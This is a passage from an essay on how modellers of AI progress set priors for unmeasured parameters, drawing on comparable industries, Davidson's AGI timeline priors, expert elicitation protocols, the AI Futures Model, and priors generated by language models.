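Erdil and colleagues, for example, estimated r for five software fields. The logs of their central estimates have a mean of 0.39, which corresponds to an r of 1.48, and a standard deviation of 0.55. Because τ also has to be estimated from these five numbers, the prior for log r in a sixth field is a Student t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. It gives a 73% chance that r exceeds one. A modeller who included only the uncertainty about the mean would get 91%.

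This calculation treats each estimate as exact, so it counts some measurement error as real differences between fields. Weighting the fields by their precision and subtracting the expected error lowers τ from 0.55 to 0.42, and the chance that r exceeds one stays a little above 70%. The same model also lowers the noisy SAT solver estimate from 3.54 to about 2.0, but raises the more precise chess estimate only from 0.83 to 0.90.

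### Returns to research in other industries

Economists have measured research productivity in several older industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues report that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) lists β for each industry with λ fixed at 1, so r is 1/β.

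| Field | Period | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors (chip density) | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.4 | 0.16 |

Progress in chips can require 18 times as many researchers as it once did and still have an r of 5, because chip density grew far faster than research effort.

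Two of the choices behind these numbers hardly matter. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as spending divided by wages, and the values above use a wage series that grows one percentage point a year faster than the one in their main results. Dividing by GDP per person instead changes each β by at most 0.2. In a 2017 version of their paper, they set λ to 0.75, which made the estimated decline in research productivity about a quarter slower. β falls by about the same proportion as λ, so r stays nearly the same.

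The choice of fields matters far more. Each row below applies the same hierarchical model to a different list.

| Fields used | Median r for a new field | 90% range | P(r > 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five software fields | 1.48 | 0.41 to 5.4 | 73% |
| Software without SAT solvers | 1.19 | 0.55 to 2.6 | 68% |
| Semiconductors and four crops | 0.42 | 0.014 to 13 | 31% |
| Four crops only | 0.23 | 0.05 to 1.1 | 6% |
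| All ten fields | 0.79 | 0.07 to 8.6 | 43% |
| Software, semiconductors, and agriculture as one field | 1.56 | 0.33 to 7.5 | 70% |

Dropping SAT solvers halves the top of the range for software but lowers the chance that r exceeds one by only five percentage points, because the median and the spread both fall. Dropping semiconductors from the older industries cuts that chance from 31% to 6%, so semiconductors are the only field in this group that keeps a high r plausible. Erdil and colleagues cite a critique by Guzey and colleagues, who argue that Bloom and colleagues' results depend on their measure of research, especially for semiconductors.

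The last two rows use nearly the same evidence. The four crops share weather, farmers and many research institutions, so they are hardly four independent draws. Bloom and colleagues also report a β of 1.6 for US agriculture as a whole, or an r of 0.63. Replacing the four crops with that single figure raises the chance that r exceeds one from 43% to 70%. No data show whether agriculture should count once or four times.

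With a second measure of research spending, cotton's β is −1.7, which means ideas about growing cotton became easier to find. This makes r negative, so a model of ln r can't include cotton, and leaving it out would remove the field most favourable to acceleration. Modelling 1/r instead keeps cotton in. With semiconductors and all four crops included, and the second measure used for the crops, the chance that λ exceeds β is 42%.

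The estimates also depend on what counts as technology. According to an essay published by the OECD, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year. These figures give a β of 1 if A is the yield, because its growth rate fell as it rose, and a β of 0 if A is the exponential of the yield, because its growth rate stayed constant. The table's β for corn is much higher because it counts only research on corn, which grew quickly. A borrowed r is therefore comparable only if both fields define A and R in similar ways.

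More studies of the same industries would reduce the error in each field's estimate but not the spread between fields. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, also found declining research productivity among firms in China and Germany. The decline is therefore less likely to be specific to the United States, but this doesn't show whether AI research is more like chip research or wheat research.

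Modellers who need separate values for λ and β can borrow those too. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira. One found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. Most of the underlying studies concern whole economies or their patents, which resemble AI software even less than chess does.

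### Waiting for a first success

Some parameters describe an event that has never happened, so even the closest cases are only loosely comparable. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to set a prior on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. His model treats each year of AI research as a trial with a constant but unknown probability p of producing AGI.

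The usual starting point for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He gave p, the probability that it rises on a given day, a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After updating, the probability of success on the next trial is the share of successes when two virtual trials, one success and one failure, are added to the observed ones.

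Davidson lets the number of virtual trials vary. If there are v virtual successes and the first trial has a probability of 1/N, then after n failures the probability that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. With one virtual success and any N, multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the probability of no success in the next m trials:

(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

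Davidson counts 64 failures between the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which founded the field, and the start of 2020.

| | Uniform prior (N = 2) | First-trial probability of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first year | 50% | 0.3% |
| Success within the first ten years | 91% | 3% |
| Success in the next year, after 64 failures | 1/66 = 1.5% | 1/364 = 0.3% |
| Success within the next 20 years, after 64 failures | 1 − 65/85 = 24% | 1 − 363/383 = 5% |

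The uniform prior is a bolder assumption than the other prior, though it looks more modest because it treats all values of p alike. It gives a 99% probability to values of p above 1%, which implies that the Dartmouth researchers were likely to succeed almost at once. This leaves out the common knowledge that very ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. The 64 failures cut the uniform prior's yearly estimate 33-fold, far more than they changed the other prior's estimate, but it still gives nearly five times the chance of success within 20 years.

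The uniform prior also depends on the unit of time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 20 years is 24% with either unit. Davidson avoids this early sensitivity by choosing the first-trial probability so that the chance of success over a longer period, such as a century, is the same whether he counts in months or years.

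The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the modeller holds the initial estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 100 trials then fail. With one virtual success the estimate falls to 1 in 200, but with ten it falls only to 1 in 110. Davidson says the modeller can use a larger v if the comparable cases are all about equally difficult, and a smaller one if they differ widely. So v serves roughly the same purpose as τ in the hierarchical model, although Davidson chooses it by judgement (between a half and one) instead of estimating it from the spread.

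#### Setting the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input. To constrain it, Davidson used four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | most |
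| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful research efforts with a median completion time of 75 years. Taking that median at face value gives a 50% chance of success within 75 years, which implies a first-trial probability of 1 in 76. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his conservative estimate assumes a 25% chance within a century, which gives about 1 in 300. He chose the size of this correction, which makes the probability about four times lower, by judgement.

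The second class guards against first-trial probabilities that imply implausibly many transformative technologies. If ten fields are each trying to build one, a high first-trial probability for all of them would imply a steady stream of such technologies every decade. The third class rests on two past transformations, and the fourth has the best data but resembles AGI least.

Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. He admits he chose these classes because he could extract a number from them, not because they were the most relevant.

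#### The 2021 forecast

With yearly trials, the central value gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's central estimate was 8% when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, and 15% when he defined it as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. These estimates are higher because he expected research and computing power to grow fast, which means more trials in the same period.

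He combined the three definitions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI will never arrive. He then adjusted the weights by how well each definition had predicted the failures so far. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036. In his model, the failures to date don't justify going much below 5%. Someone with a lower estimate must have expected, before anyone had tried to build AGI, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

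#### Later evidence

Six more years without AGI brought the count to 70 failures at the start of 2026. That lowers the central yearly estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, and the estimate under the uniform prior from 20% to 12%. By contrast, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates over five years. Central estimates from the markets and the computing models are now in the 2030s. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it.

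The two kinds of forecast diverge because Davidson's framework excludes evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. It counts a system that can do 90% of cognitive tasks as one more failure, the same as a system that can do none. Davidson listed this weakness in 2021. He thought it made the near-term figures too high because AI was still so far from AGI, but it now seems to make them too low.

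His assumptions about inputs are also out of date. He assumed that spending on computation would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop growing, but OpenAI budgeted that much for research compute in 2024 alone. Trials in the version based on computing power have therefore probably accumulated much faster than he expected.

None of this refutes an estimate of 8% by 2036, which is still ten years away. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to check any of its methods against. But the framework's output was always meant as a prior to be updated, and anyone who still quotes it as a forecast is leaving out the most informative evidence since 2021.

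### Working back from the economy's behaviour

Macroeconomists often have no comparable case for a parameter but do know how the economy behaves. Studies of individual firms or households can supply priors for some parameters of DSGE models, the kind that McDonald and Shalizi tested, but not for those that govern shocks, which nobody observes directly. In 2008 Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide proposed deriving priors for these parameters from beliefs about moments, which are summary statistics of observable data such as the variance of output growth or its correlation with inflation.

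A simple case shows why this differs from setting a prior on each parameter separately. Suppose output growth carries over a share ρ of last quarter's deviation from normal and adds a new shock with standard deviation s. The standard deviation of growth is then s/√(1 − ρ²). If the modeller believes this is about 1%, a ρ of 0.5 requires an s of 0.87%, and a ρ of 0.95 requires an s of 0.31%. Independent priors would allow a ρ of 0.95 with an s of 0.87%, which would make growth nearly three times as variable as the modeller believes.

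Del Negro and Schorfheide avoid such pairs by multiplying an initial prior by a term that measures how closely the model's moments match prior beliefs about them. This makes previously independent parameters correlated. The method is similar to discarding impossible draws of λ and β, except that a poor match gradually reduces a draw's weight instead of removing the draw.

Del Negro and Schorfheide's method also makes comparisons between models fairer. If two models contain different mechanisms, the same prior on a shared parameter can make one of them predict a much more volatile economy. Deriving each model's prior from the same moments gives the models parameters that produce similar data. Del Negro and Schorfheide used this method to study how slowly prices and wages adjust, and found that the choice of prior affected which frictions seemed important.

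The moments have to come from a source other than the data in the likelihood to avoid double counting. Macroeconomists can take them from the decades before their sample begins, but AI researchers have no comparable earlier period.

### Which cases are comparable?

A prior borrowed from comparable cases depends on the choice of cases, which is also unmeasured. AI research is a kind of software development, a branch of science, an ambitious engineering project and an industry with rising costs, and each description suggests a different list of cases, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. Even within Davidson's most informative class, his lower bound and his optimistic estimate differ 60-fold, and the chance of AGI by 2036 ranges from 0.5% to 12%. His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably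 have lowered the result.

Reference classes are also too coarse to distinguish between similar goals. Davidson concedes that his reference classes would give about the same answer for a slightly easier or harder version of AGI. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116.

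A modeller who is unsure which reference class to use can put a prior on the classes themselves. Suppose the modeller gives equal weight to two classes, one implying a first-trial probability of 1 in 50 and the other 1 in 1,000. The probability of 64 straight failures was 43% under the first class and 94% under the second, so updating on that record shifts the weights from 50:50 to about 32:68. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5%. This method makes disagreement over the classes explicit and lets data inform it, though the modeller still chooses the initial weights and the list of classes.

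Modellers can also compare cases by their features instead of their names. The six computing fields above, counting semiconductors, have a typical r of about 1.8, against 0.23 for the crops, so a model could let r depend on whether a field is about computing. But ten fields are enough to support perhaps one or two such features. A modeller who picks the feature after seeing which fields have high returns will also make the pattern look more reliable than it is.

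One way to test these priors is to leave out one field at a time and predict it from other fields. A prior based on the four other software fields gives a 90% range of 0.55 to 2.6 for SAT solvers, whose estimate is 3.54. A prior based on the four crops gives about a 1% chance of an r as high as that of semiconductors. Both misses suggest that priors from a handful of similar fields are too narrow, even when they include the spread between fields.

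Davidson's defence is that several weak arguments from different classes can together narrow the range, even if no single one deserves much trust. That works only if their errors are fairly independent, but the same person chose and interpreted all four classes. A better defence is that a wide prior also assumes a reference class, and naming the class at least shows critics what to dispute. A uniform prior on p, for example, places AGI among events that are as likely as not to happen in the first year, a class almost nobody would choose deliberately.

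Comparable cases alone can't supply a prior for r with hardware held constant. Computing power was growing while all the measured software fields advanced, so AI research on a fixed stock of chips isn't exchangeable with them, and the modeller has to adjust for the difference by judgement.

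## Priors elicited from experts

In most takeoff models, the person who builds the model also makes the judgements that no data can settle, such as how much to lower r when the stock of chips stops growing. Elicitation protocols are procedures for getting such judgements from experts and turning them into probability distributions. The elasticity of substitution σ between research labour and computing power is a good test case because statistical estimates of it conflict and few people have an intuition about it.

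### From a question to a distribution

An analyst first chooses the experts, who for σ should include people who have run large AI experiments and who disagree with each other. Some panels add people with a record of accurate forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), these are "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They stayed accurate on geopolitical questions for years, but that doesn't show they can predict AI research as well.

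The analyst then gives everyone the same summary of the evidence and explains the common biases. People tend to stay close to the first number they think of (anchoring), and their ranges are usually too narrow, which practice questions with known answers make obvious. A workshop may spend several hours on one quantity, whereas experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

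The wording of a question can affect an expert's answer more than the briefing does. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they were asked for odds of 1 in X and given examples such as being struck by lightning. A careful analyst therefore asks for the same belief in two ways and has the expert resolve any conflict.

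Suppose an analyst asks an expert how many times faster AI software would improve if a company had unlimited research labour as good as its present staff, but no more computing power. The analyst asks for the lowest and highest plausible answers first, so that the expert doesn't anchor on a best guess, and then for the median and quartiles. The expert gives a median of 6 and quartiles of 4 and 9. These answers fit a lognormal distribution, which means that the natural logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is 0.60.

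The analyst now tells the expert that the fitted curve implies a 90% range of 2.2 to 16 and a 2.3% chance of a speed-up above 20. The expert never stated that 2.3%, which depends on the shape of the curve. A Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom on the log scale, with the same quartiles but fatter tails, would make it 5.4%. If the expert thinks 10% is more accurate, the analyst changes the curve or asks about the quartiles again.

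The method of combining several experts' priors also affects the result. Suppose one expert's median speed-up is 3 and another's is 15, each with the same spread as before. Averaging their probabilities gives a 39% chance of a speed-up above 10. Averaging the logarithms of their quantiles gives a curve with a median of 6.7 and lowers that chance to 25%. The second method hides their disagreement by centering the curve in the middle of the range, where neither expert put much probability.

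### Seeking agreement or keeping score

Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield protocol, which combines experts' judgements through discussion. Each expert first gives a judgement privately. A facilitator shows everyone the probability distributions fitted to these judgements, and the experts explain their differences. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. Nobody has to change their mind, which makes agreement easier to reach.

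Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, combines experts by arithmetic. It asks them for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on the quantities of interest, and also on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The method compares these shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ, by calculating

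2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

for N questions, with empty intervals counting as zero. It then finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the calibration score. Multiplying it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are gives the expert's weight, and experts below a cut-off get no weight.

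The score punishes overconfidence very heavily. Take ten test questions, with errors split evenly above and below.

| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

The first expert gets over 400 times the weight of the third unless the third gives much narrower ranges. One or two experts can therefore hold nearly all the weight in a panel of ten.

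Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by narrowness. Equal weights were better calibrated, but Cooke's weights won on the combined measure because they gave much narrower ranges. A modeller worried mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

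The Sheffield protocol has no comparable database, because it doesn't need test questions and so produces no scores. In a large forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies, people who shared information in teams were more accurate than people working alone. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the protocol, because those teams didn't have to agree on one distribution. Discussion can correct misunderstandings that would remain if the experts' answers were only combined mathematically, but it can also let one confident person sway the group.

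Cooke's method is particularly hard to apply to takeoff models. Good test questions exist for short-term AI progress, such as those in the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses, but nobody knows whether people who predict next year's benchmark results well are also good at predicting research with unlimited AI labour. The calibration test also treats the questions as independent, but an expert who underestimates the overall pace of AI progress can miss six answers because of that one mistake.

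For σ, a sensible compromise is to hold a Sheffield-style discussion, publish the private judgements alongside the agreed curve, and use test questions to train the experts but not to weight their answers. Publishing both the judgements and the curve lets readers see whether the agreement came from evidence or from politeness.

### Ask for a speed-up instead of σ

An expert could be asked for σ directly, but the difference between 0.61 and 0.83 looks small and means little to most people. It means much more as a difference in research speed. Forethought starts from equal amounts of labour and computing power and gives them equal weights. With labour at L times its present level and computing power unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of

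M = [0.5 L^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below one, the ceiling on M is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.7 | about 3 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 5.9 | about 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Solving the last column for σ gives

σ = ln M / ln(2M)

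so an expert who can judge the speed-up has supplied a prior on σ without needing to know what σ is. The expert with a median of 6 and a 90% range of 2.2 to 16 has a median σ of 0.72 and a range of 0.54 to 0.80. By comparison, a flat prior on σ between 0 and 1 gives a 50% chance that unlimited labour wouldn't even double the speed of research, and a 17% chance of a speed-up above 30. Few people who choose that prior probably mean to say either.

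Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports AI researchers' answers to a similar question. They thought that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster with abundant AI labour, but stressed their uncertainty. If "abundant" means unlimited, that range gives a σ between 0.50 and 0.81. If it means a thousand times today's labour, the upper value of σ rises to 0.93, so the question has to state the amount of labour.

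METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI matched top researchers. With computing power fixed and labour unlimited, a threefold speed-up corresponds to a σ of 0.61, so each answer gives one point on a prior for σ. But the question was about overall progress, and companies may still be buying chips in that scenario, so a modeller would first have to remove the contribution of the extra computing power.

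Outcome questions also have to name the right outcome. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses the same kind of production function to convert code into research value, because researchers also think, write and run experiments. If code and everything else have equal weights and only code grows, eight times the code makes research 2.8 times as productive at σ = 1 and 1.8 times at σ = 0.5. (This σ is between code and other work, so it needn't equal the one for labour and computing power.)

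### How far the formula can stretch

Converting a speed-up to σ assumes that the formula holds for far more labour than has ever been observed. History gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose that in the early 2010s AI researchers had a hundred-millionth of today's computing power and a thousandth of today's research labour. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights today, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by 0.0005%, which seems implausibly small. With σ = 0.83 the figure is about 6%, which is more plausible.

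A defender of a low σ can count near-frontier experiments instead of computing power, as Whitfill and Wu do in their second specification. The number of these experiments has changed much less than computing power has, so the formula no longer implies that the early researchers were useless. This removes the objection to a low σ, but the expert then has to estimate σ for experiments rather than computing power.

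The implied σ also depends on the starting weights. A threefold limit implies a σ of 0.61 if labour has a weight of one half, and 0.73 if it has a weight of one third. AI researchers might also change how research is done. Forethought's interviewees suggested that AI researchers could remove subtle bugs, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones. If an expert's answer includes these gains, the σ calculated from it will reflect them as well as substitution.

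If the forecast needs only the speed-up at the amount of labour the expert was asked about, the modeller can still use the expert's answer directly, without σ. But a σ fitted at one amount of labour may not hold at another. Asking each expert for the speed-up with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the labour would show whether a single σ fits all three answers.

Cunningham and colleagues think the form of the research function isn't at all obvious, because it depends on how AI systems differ from people. As a cheap substitute for randomised experiments, they suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. These changes are close to what managers have experienced. But the answers would do little to narrow down σ, because managers can't judge progress finely enough. With equal weights and λ = 1, doubling the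 researchers speeds up progress by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 40% if σ is 0.83, and by 41% if σ is 1.

The survey would measure λ better than σ. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort and multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so an answer of 1.5 implies a λ of 0.58. Questions about σ would have to involve changes of ten times or more, which managers have less experience with.

### Letting an algorithm find the prior

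If a model has one unknown parameter, a formula can turn the expert's prediction into a prior. If it has several, the modeller could adjust the priors by hand until the model's predictions match the expert's, but this becomes impractical in a complicated model. *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors* (Manderson and Goudie, 2024) automates the search for priors that produce a match.

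The method needs a target distribution for something observable and a family of priors whose means and spreads aren't yet fixed. In one example, a medical model in which some patients are cured, the target puts 5% of patients in the cured group and gives a distribution of times until the event for the others. The algorithm tries different settings for the priors, simulates patients from each, and keeps the settings that minimize the measured distance between the simulated and target distributions.

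Many different priors can match the target almost equally well, because one observable quantity usually can't determine several parameters. Manderson and Goudie's algorithm breaks near-ties by preferring wider priors. It minimises

ln D − κ × (average of ln SD over the parameters)

where SD is each parameter's prior standard deviation and κ sets how much width matters compared with fit.

In growth models, the problem of scale recurs with this rule. Suppose an expert predicts how fast software efficiency will grow if research effort keeps tripling every year. On a balanced growth path, this prediction determines only the ratio r = λ/β. The algorithm then makes the priors on λ and β as wide as it can while keeping r near the value that the prediction implies. The widest prior on β differs from the widest prior on 1/β, so the result depends on which one the model uses.

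Asking the expert a second question works better than using a rule about width. If the expert also predicts how a sudden tenfold increase in research effort would change the rate of progress, the answer gives λ, and the two predictions together determine β. Manderson and Goudie also describe earlier methods in which experts label simulated outcomes as plausible or implausible, which may suit experts who dislike giving quantiles.

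### When inputs and outcomes disagree

Experts can give reasonable answers about every input to a model and still reject what those answers imply. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how far the implied results can be from what forecasters believe. It uses answers from the XPT, a 2022 tournament on existential risks in which superforecasters and experts predicted quantities such as future spending on AI training, as inputs to a model that Epoch AI published in 2023.

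| Probability of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From their inputs and Epoch AI's model | 53% | 65% |
| Asked directly | 3.75% | 16% |

The direct answers weren't necessarily wrong, since the forecasters hadn't chosen the model or all of its inputs. If they had seen the 53%, they could have changed an input, rejected one of the model's assumptions or revised their direct answer. They didn't see it, so nobody can tell which of the two numbers they would have kept. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* took the prior for one unmeasured parameter from a poll of Epoch staff, with an 80% range from 2,000 to 222,000.

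### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's successor to *AI 2027*, predicts when AI will automate all coding at an AI company, when it will then match the best human researchers, and how quickly it will improve after that. The team had to set many unmeasured parameters. They write that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

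One of these priors concerns research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and picking and interpreting experiments. Based partly on a survey of 12 people, the model makes a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times as good at this as the median researcher. It extends this pattern beyond the human range, up to an eventual limit, so an AI three times as far above the median as that top researcher would be 3.7³, or about 50 times, as good as the median. The respondents could compare colleagues from experience, but none of them has met a researcher that good.

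For other parameters, the team used judgements about outcomes. It based one on its estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. The prior on the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour has a 90% range of 2 to 201 times. In the equal-weight formula above, that range would put σ between 0.50 and 0.88. To estimate how fast AI taste improves, the team used how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other tasks.

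Small surveys can give misleading estimates when respondents misunderstand the question. In late 2024 the team asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, and the researchers estimated a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. A member of the team later thought this was too high, because at least two respondents seemed to have confused faster work with faster progress. A facilitator could have caught that mistake by talking with them.

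With Eli Lifland's parameters, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, if only taste improves. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. That figure depends on the surveys, analogies with other tasks and guesses behind those parameters.

Team members also compared the model's results with their own judgment. Lifland moved his median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages. He raised the chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo found that the model's results conflicted with his intuition, decided that his intuition was probably wrong, and kept the model's median with a wider spread. The team published these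 adjustments separately, which was good practice because readers can accept the model and reject the adjustments. In January 2026 the team also corrected its comparison with the *AI 2027* model, which made the new model's takeoff slightly slower.

The same few people built the model, set most of the parameters and judged the output. A Sheffield-style panel would add people who disagree with them. Readers can already enter their own values on the model's website.

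### How well AI forecasters have done

Recent results suggest that experts' ranges for AI progress have been too narrow, and the misses on benchmarks have mostly been underestimates. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

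There were only four questions, all about related technologies, so a single underestimate of the general pace of progress could explain the errors on all of them. The results are still a reason not to assume that forecasters with a good record in geopolitics will be as accurate about AI. The experts did better than the superforecasters but also underestimated progress.

Forecasts of inputs have also been wrong. AI Futures Project reports that the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings. Computing power and algorithms then advanced faster than he expected, and with updated inputs the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland, by contrast, now thinks the *AI 2027* timelines model gave dates that were too early. Its median for superhuman coding was December 2028, when his own was 2030.

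Long-range answers are also unstable. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 answers depended heavily on whether respondents gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. A modeller who elicits priors from the same community should widen the ranges and allow for a shared error, which adding respondents won't average out. If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only about as accurate as that of 1.2 independent experts.

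### Priors from language models

Language models are trained on more of the literature than any expert has read and are available at any hour, so statisticians have started using them to generate priors. The simplest method is to describe the parameter and ask for a distribution. Michael Riegler and colleagues tried this in 2025 on heart disease and concrete strength. The resulting priors had the right direction for every effect, but the moderately informative ones were often too confident and fitted the data poorly.

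Another method builds the prior from artificial data generated by an AI system. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, tested it with several kinds of AI system (this O'Hagan is Sean, not Anthony). In one test, a neural network predicted the activity of yeast genes, and the prior built from its predictions had as much weight as the real data. The resulting 90% intervals almost never contained the true value. In a test on income data from California, coverage got worse as the real sample grew, because the weight of the biased prior grew with the sample size.

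Choi and O'Hagan fixed this by comparing the AI's predictions with real measurements and correcting the predictions before building the prior. Coverage in both tests returned to roughly the intended level. In a third test, GPT-5.5 predicted the diagnoses of patients with skin diseases. The corrected prior raised a classifier's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while the uncorrected prior raised it by at most 1.5.

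The correction requires measurements of the quantity, so it can't be applied to an unmeasured parameter. A modeller could check a language model on r for chess or computer vision, but the published estimates may well be in its training data, so a correct answer might show only that the model has memorized them.

Eliciting a prior from a language model can lead to double counting. Suppose the model bases its prior for r on the published computer vision estimate, with its 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, and the modeller then updates on the same estimate. The range shrinks to about 0.95 to 2.1, and the probability that r exceeds one rises from 84% to 92%, although no new evidence has been added. Human experts have read the same papers, but an analyst can ask them which evidence they used and leave it out of the likelihood. A language model can also list its sources, but the list may not match what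 shaped its answer.

Misra (2025), in *Foundation Priors*, describes another loop, in which users often rewrite a prompt until the answer looks reasonable, so the answer they keep partly reflects what they already believed. If they then count it as evidence, they use their own prior twice. Misra proposes treating the output as a subjective prior, with a trust parameter that sets its weight. Asking more often doesn't help. If 1,000 answers about r average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, their standard error is below 0.01, but this measures the language model's consistency, not its accuracy.

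Language models are safer in the earlier steps of an elicitation. They can collect the evidence for the experts' briefing, suggest reasons why a range might be too narrow, or word a question in several ways to test for framing effects. People can check each of these outputs, which they can't do with a probability distribution for a quantity nobody has measured.

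## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the prior

Another modeller could reasonably have chosen a different prior, whether the original came from comparable cases, a panel of experts or a guess. A sensitivity analysis checks whether a different prior would have changed the conclusion. The simplest kind takes a few extra runs of the model, and the more ambitious kinds consider many values or many priors at once.

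### Changing one parameter at a time

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. They run scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change without assigning probabilities to them. In every scenario, they set the elasticity of capital supply to 3. This parameter, which nobody has measured, determines how much more capital becomes available when its owners can earn a higher return. Korinek and colleagues then reran the substantial and extreme scenarios with other values for the elasticity, changing nothing else.

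| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, extreme scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario | Average wage, substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | −9.2% | −1.6% |
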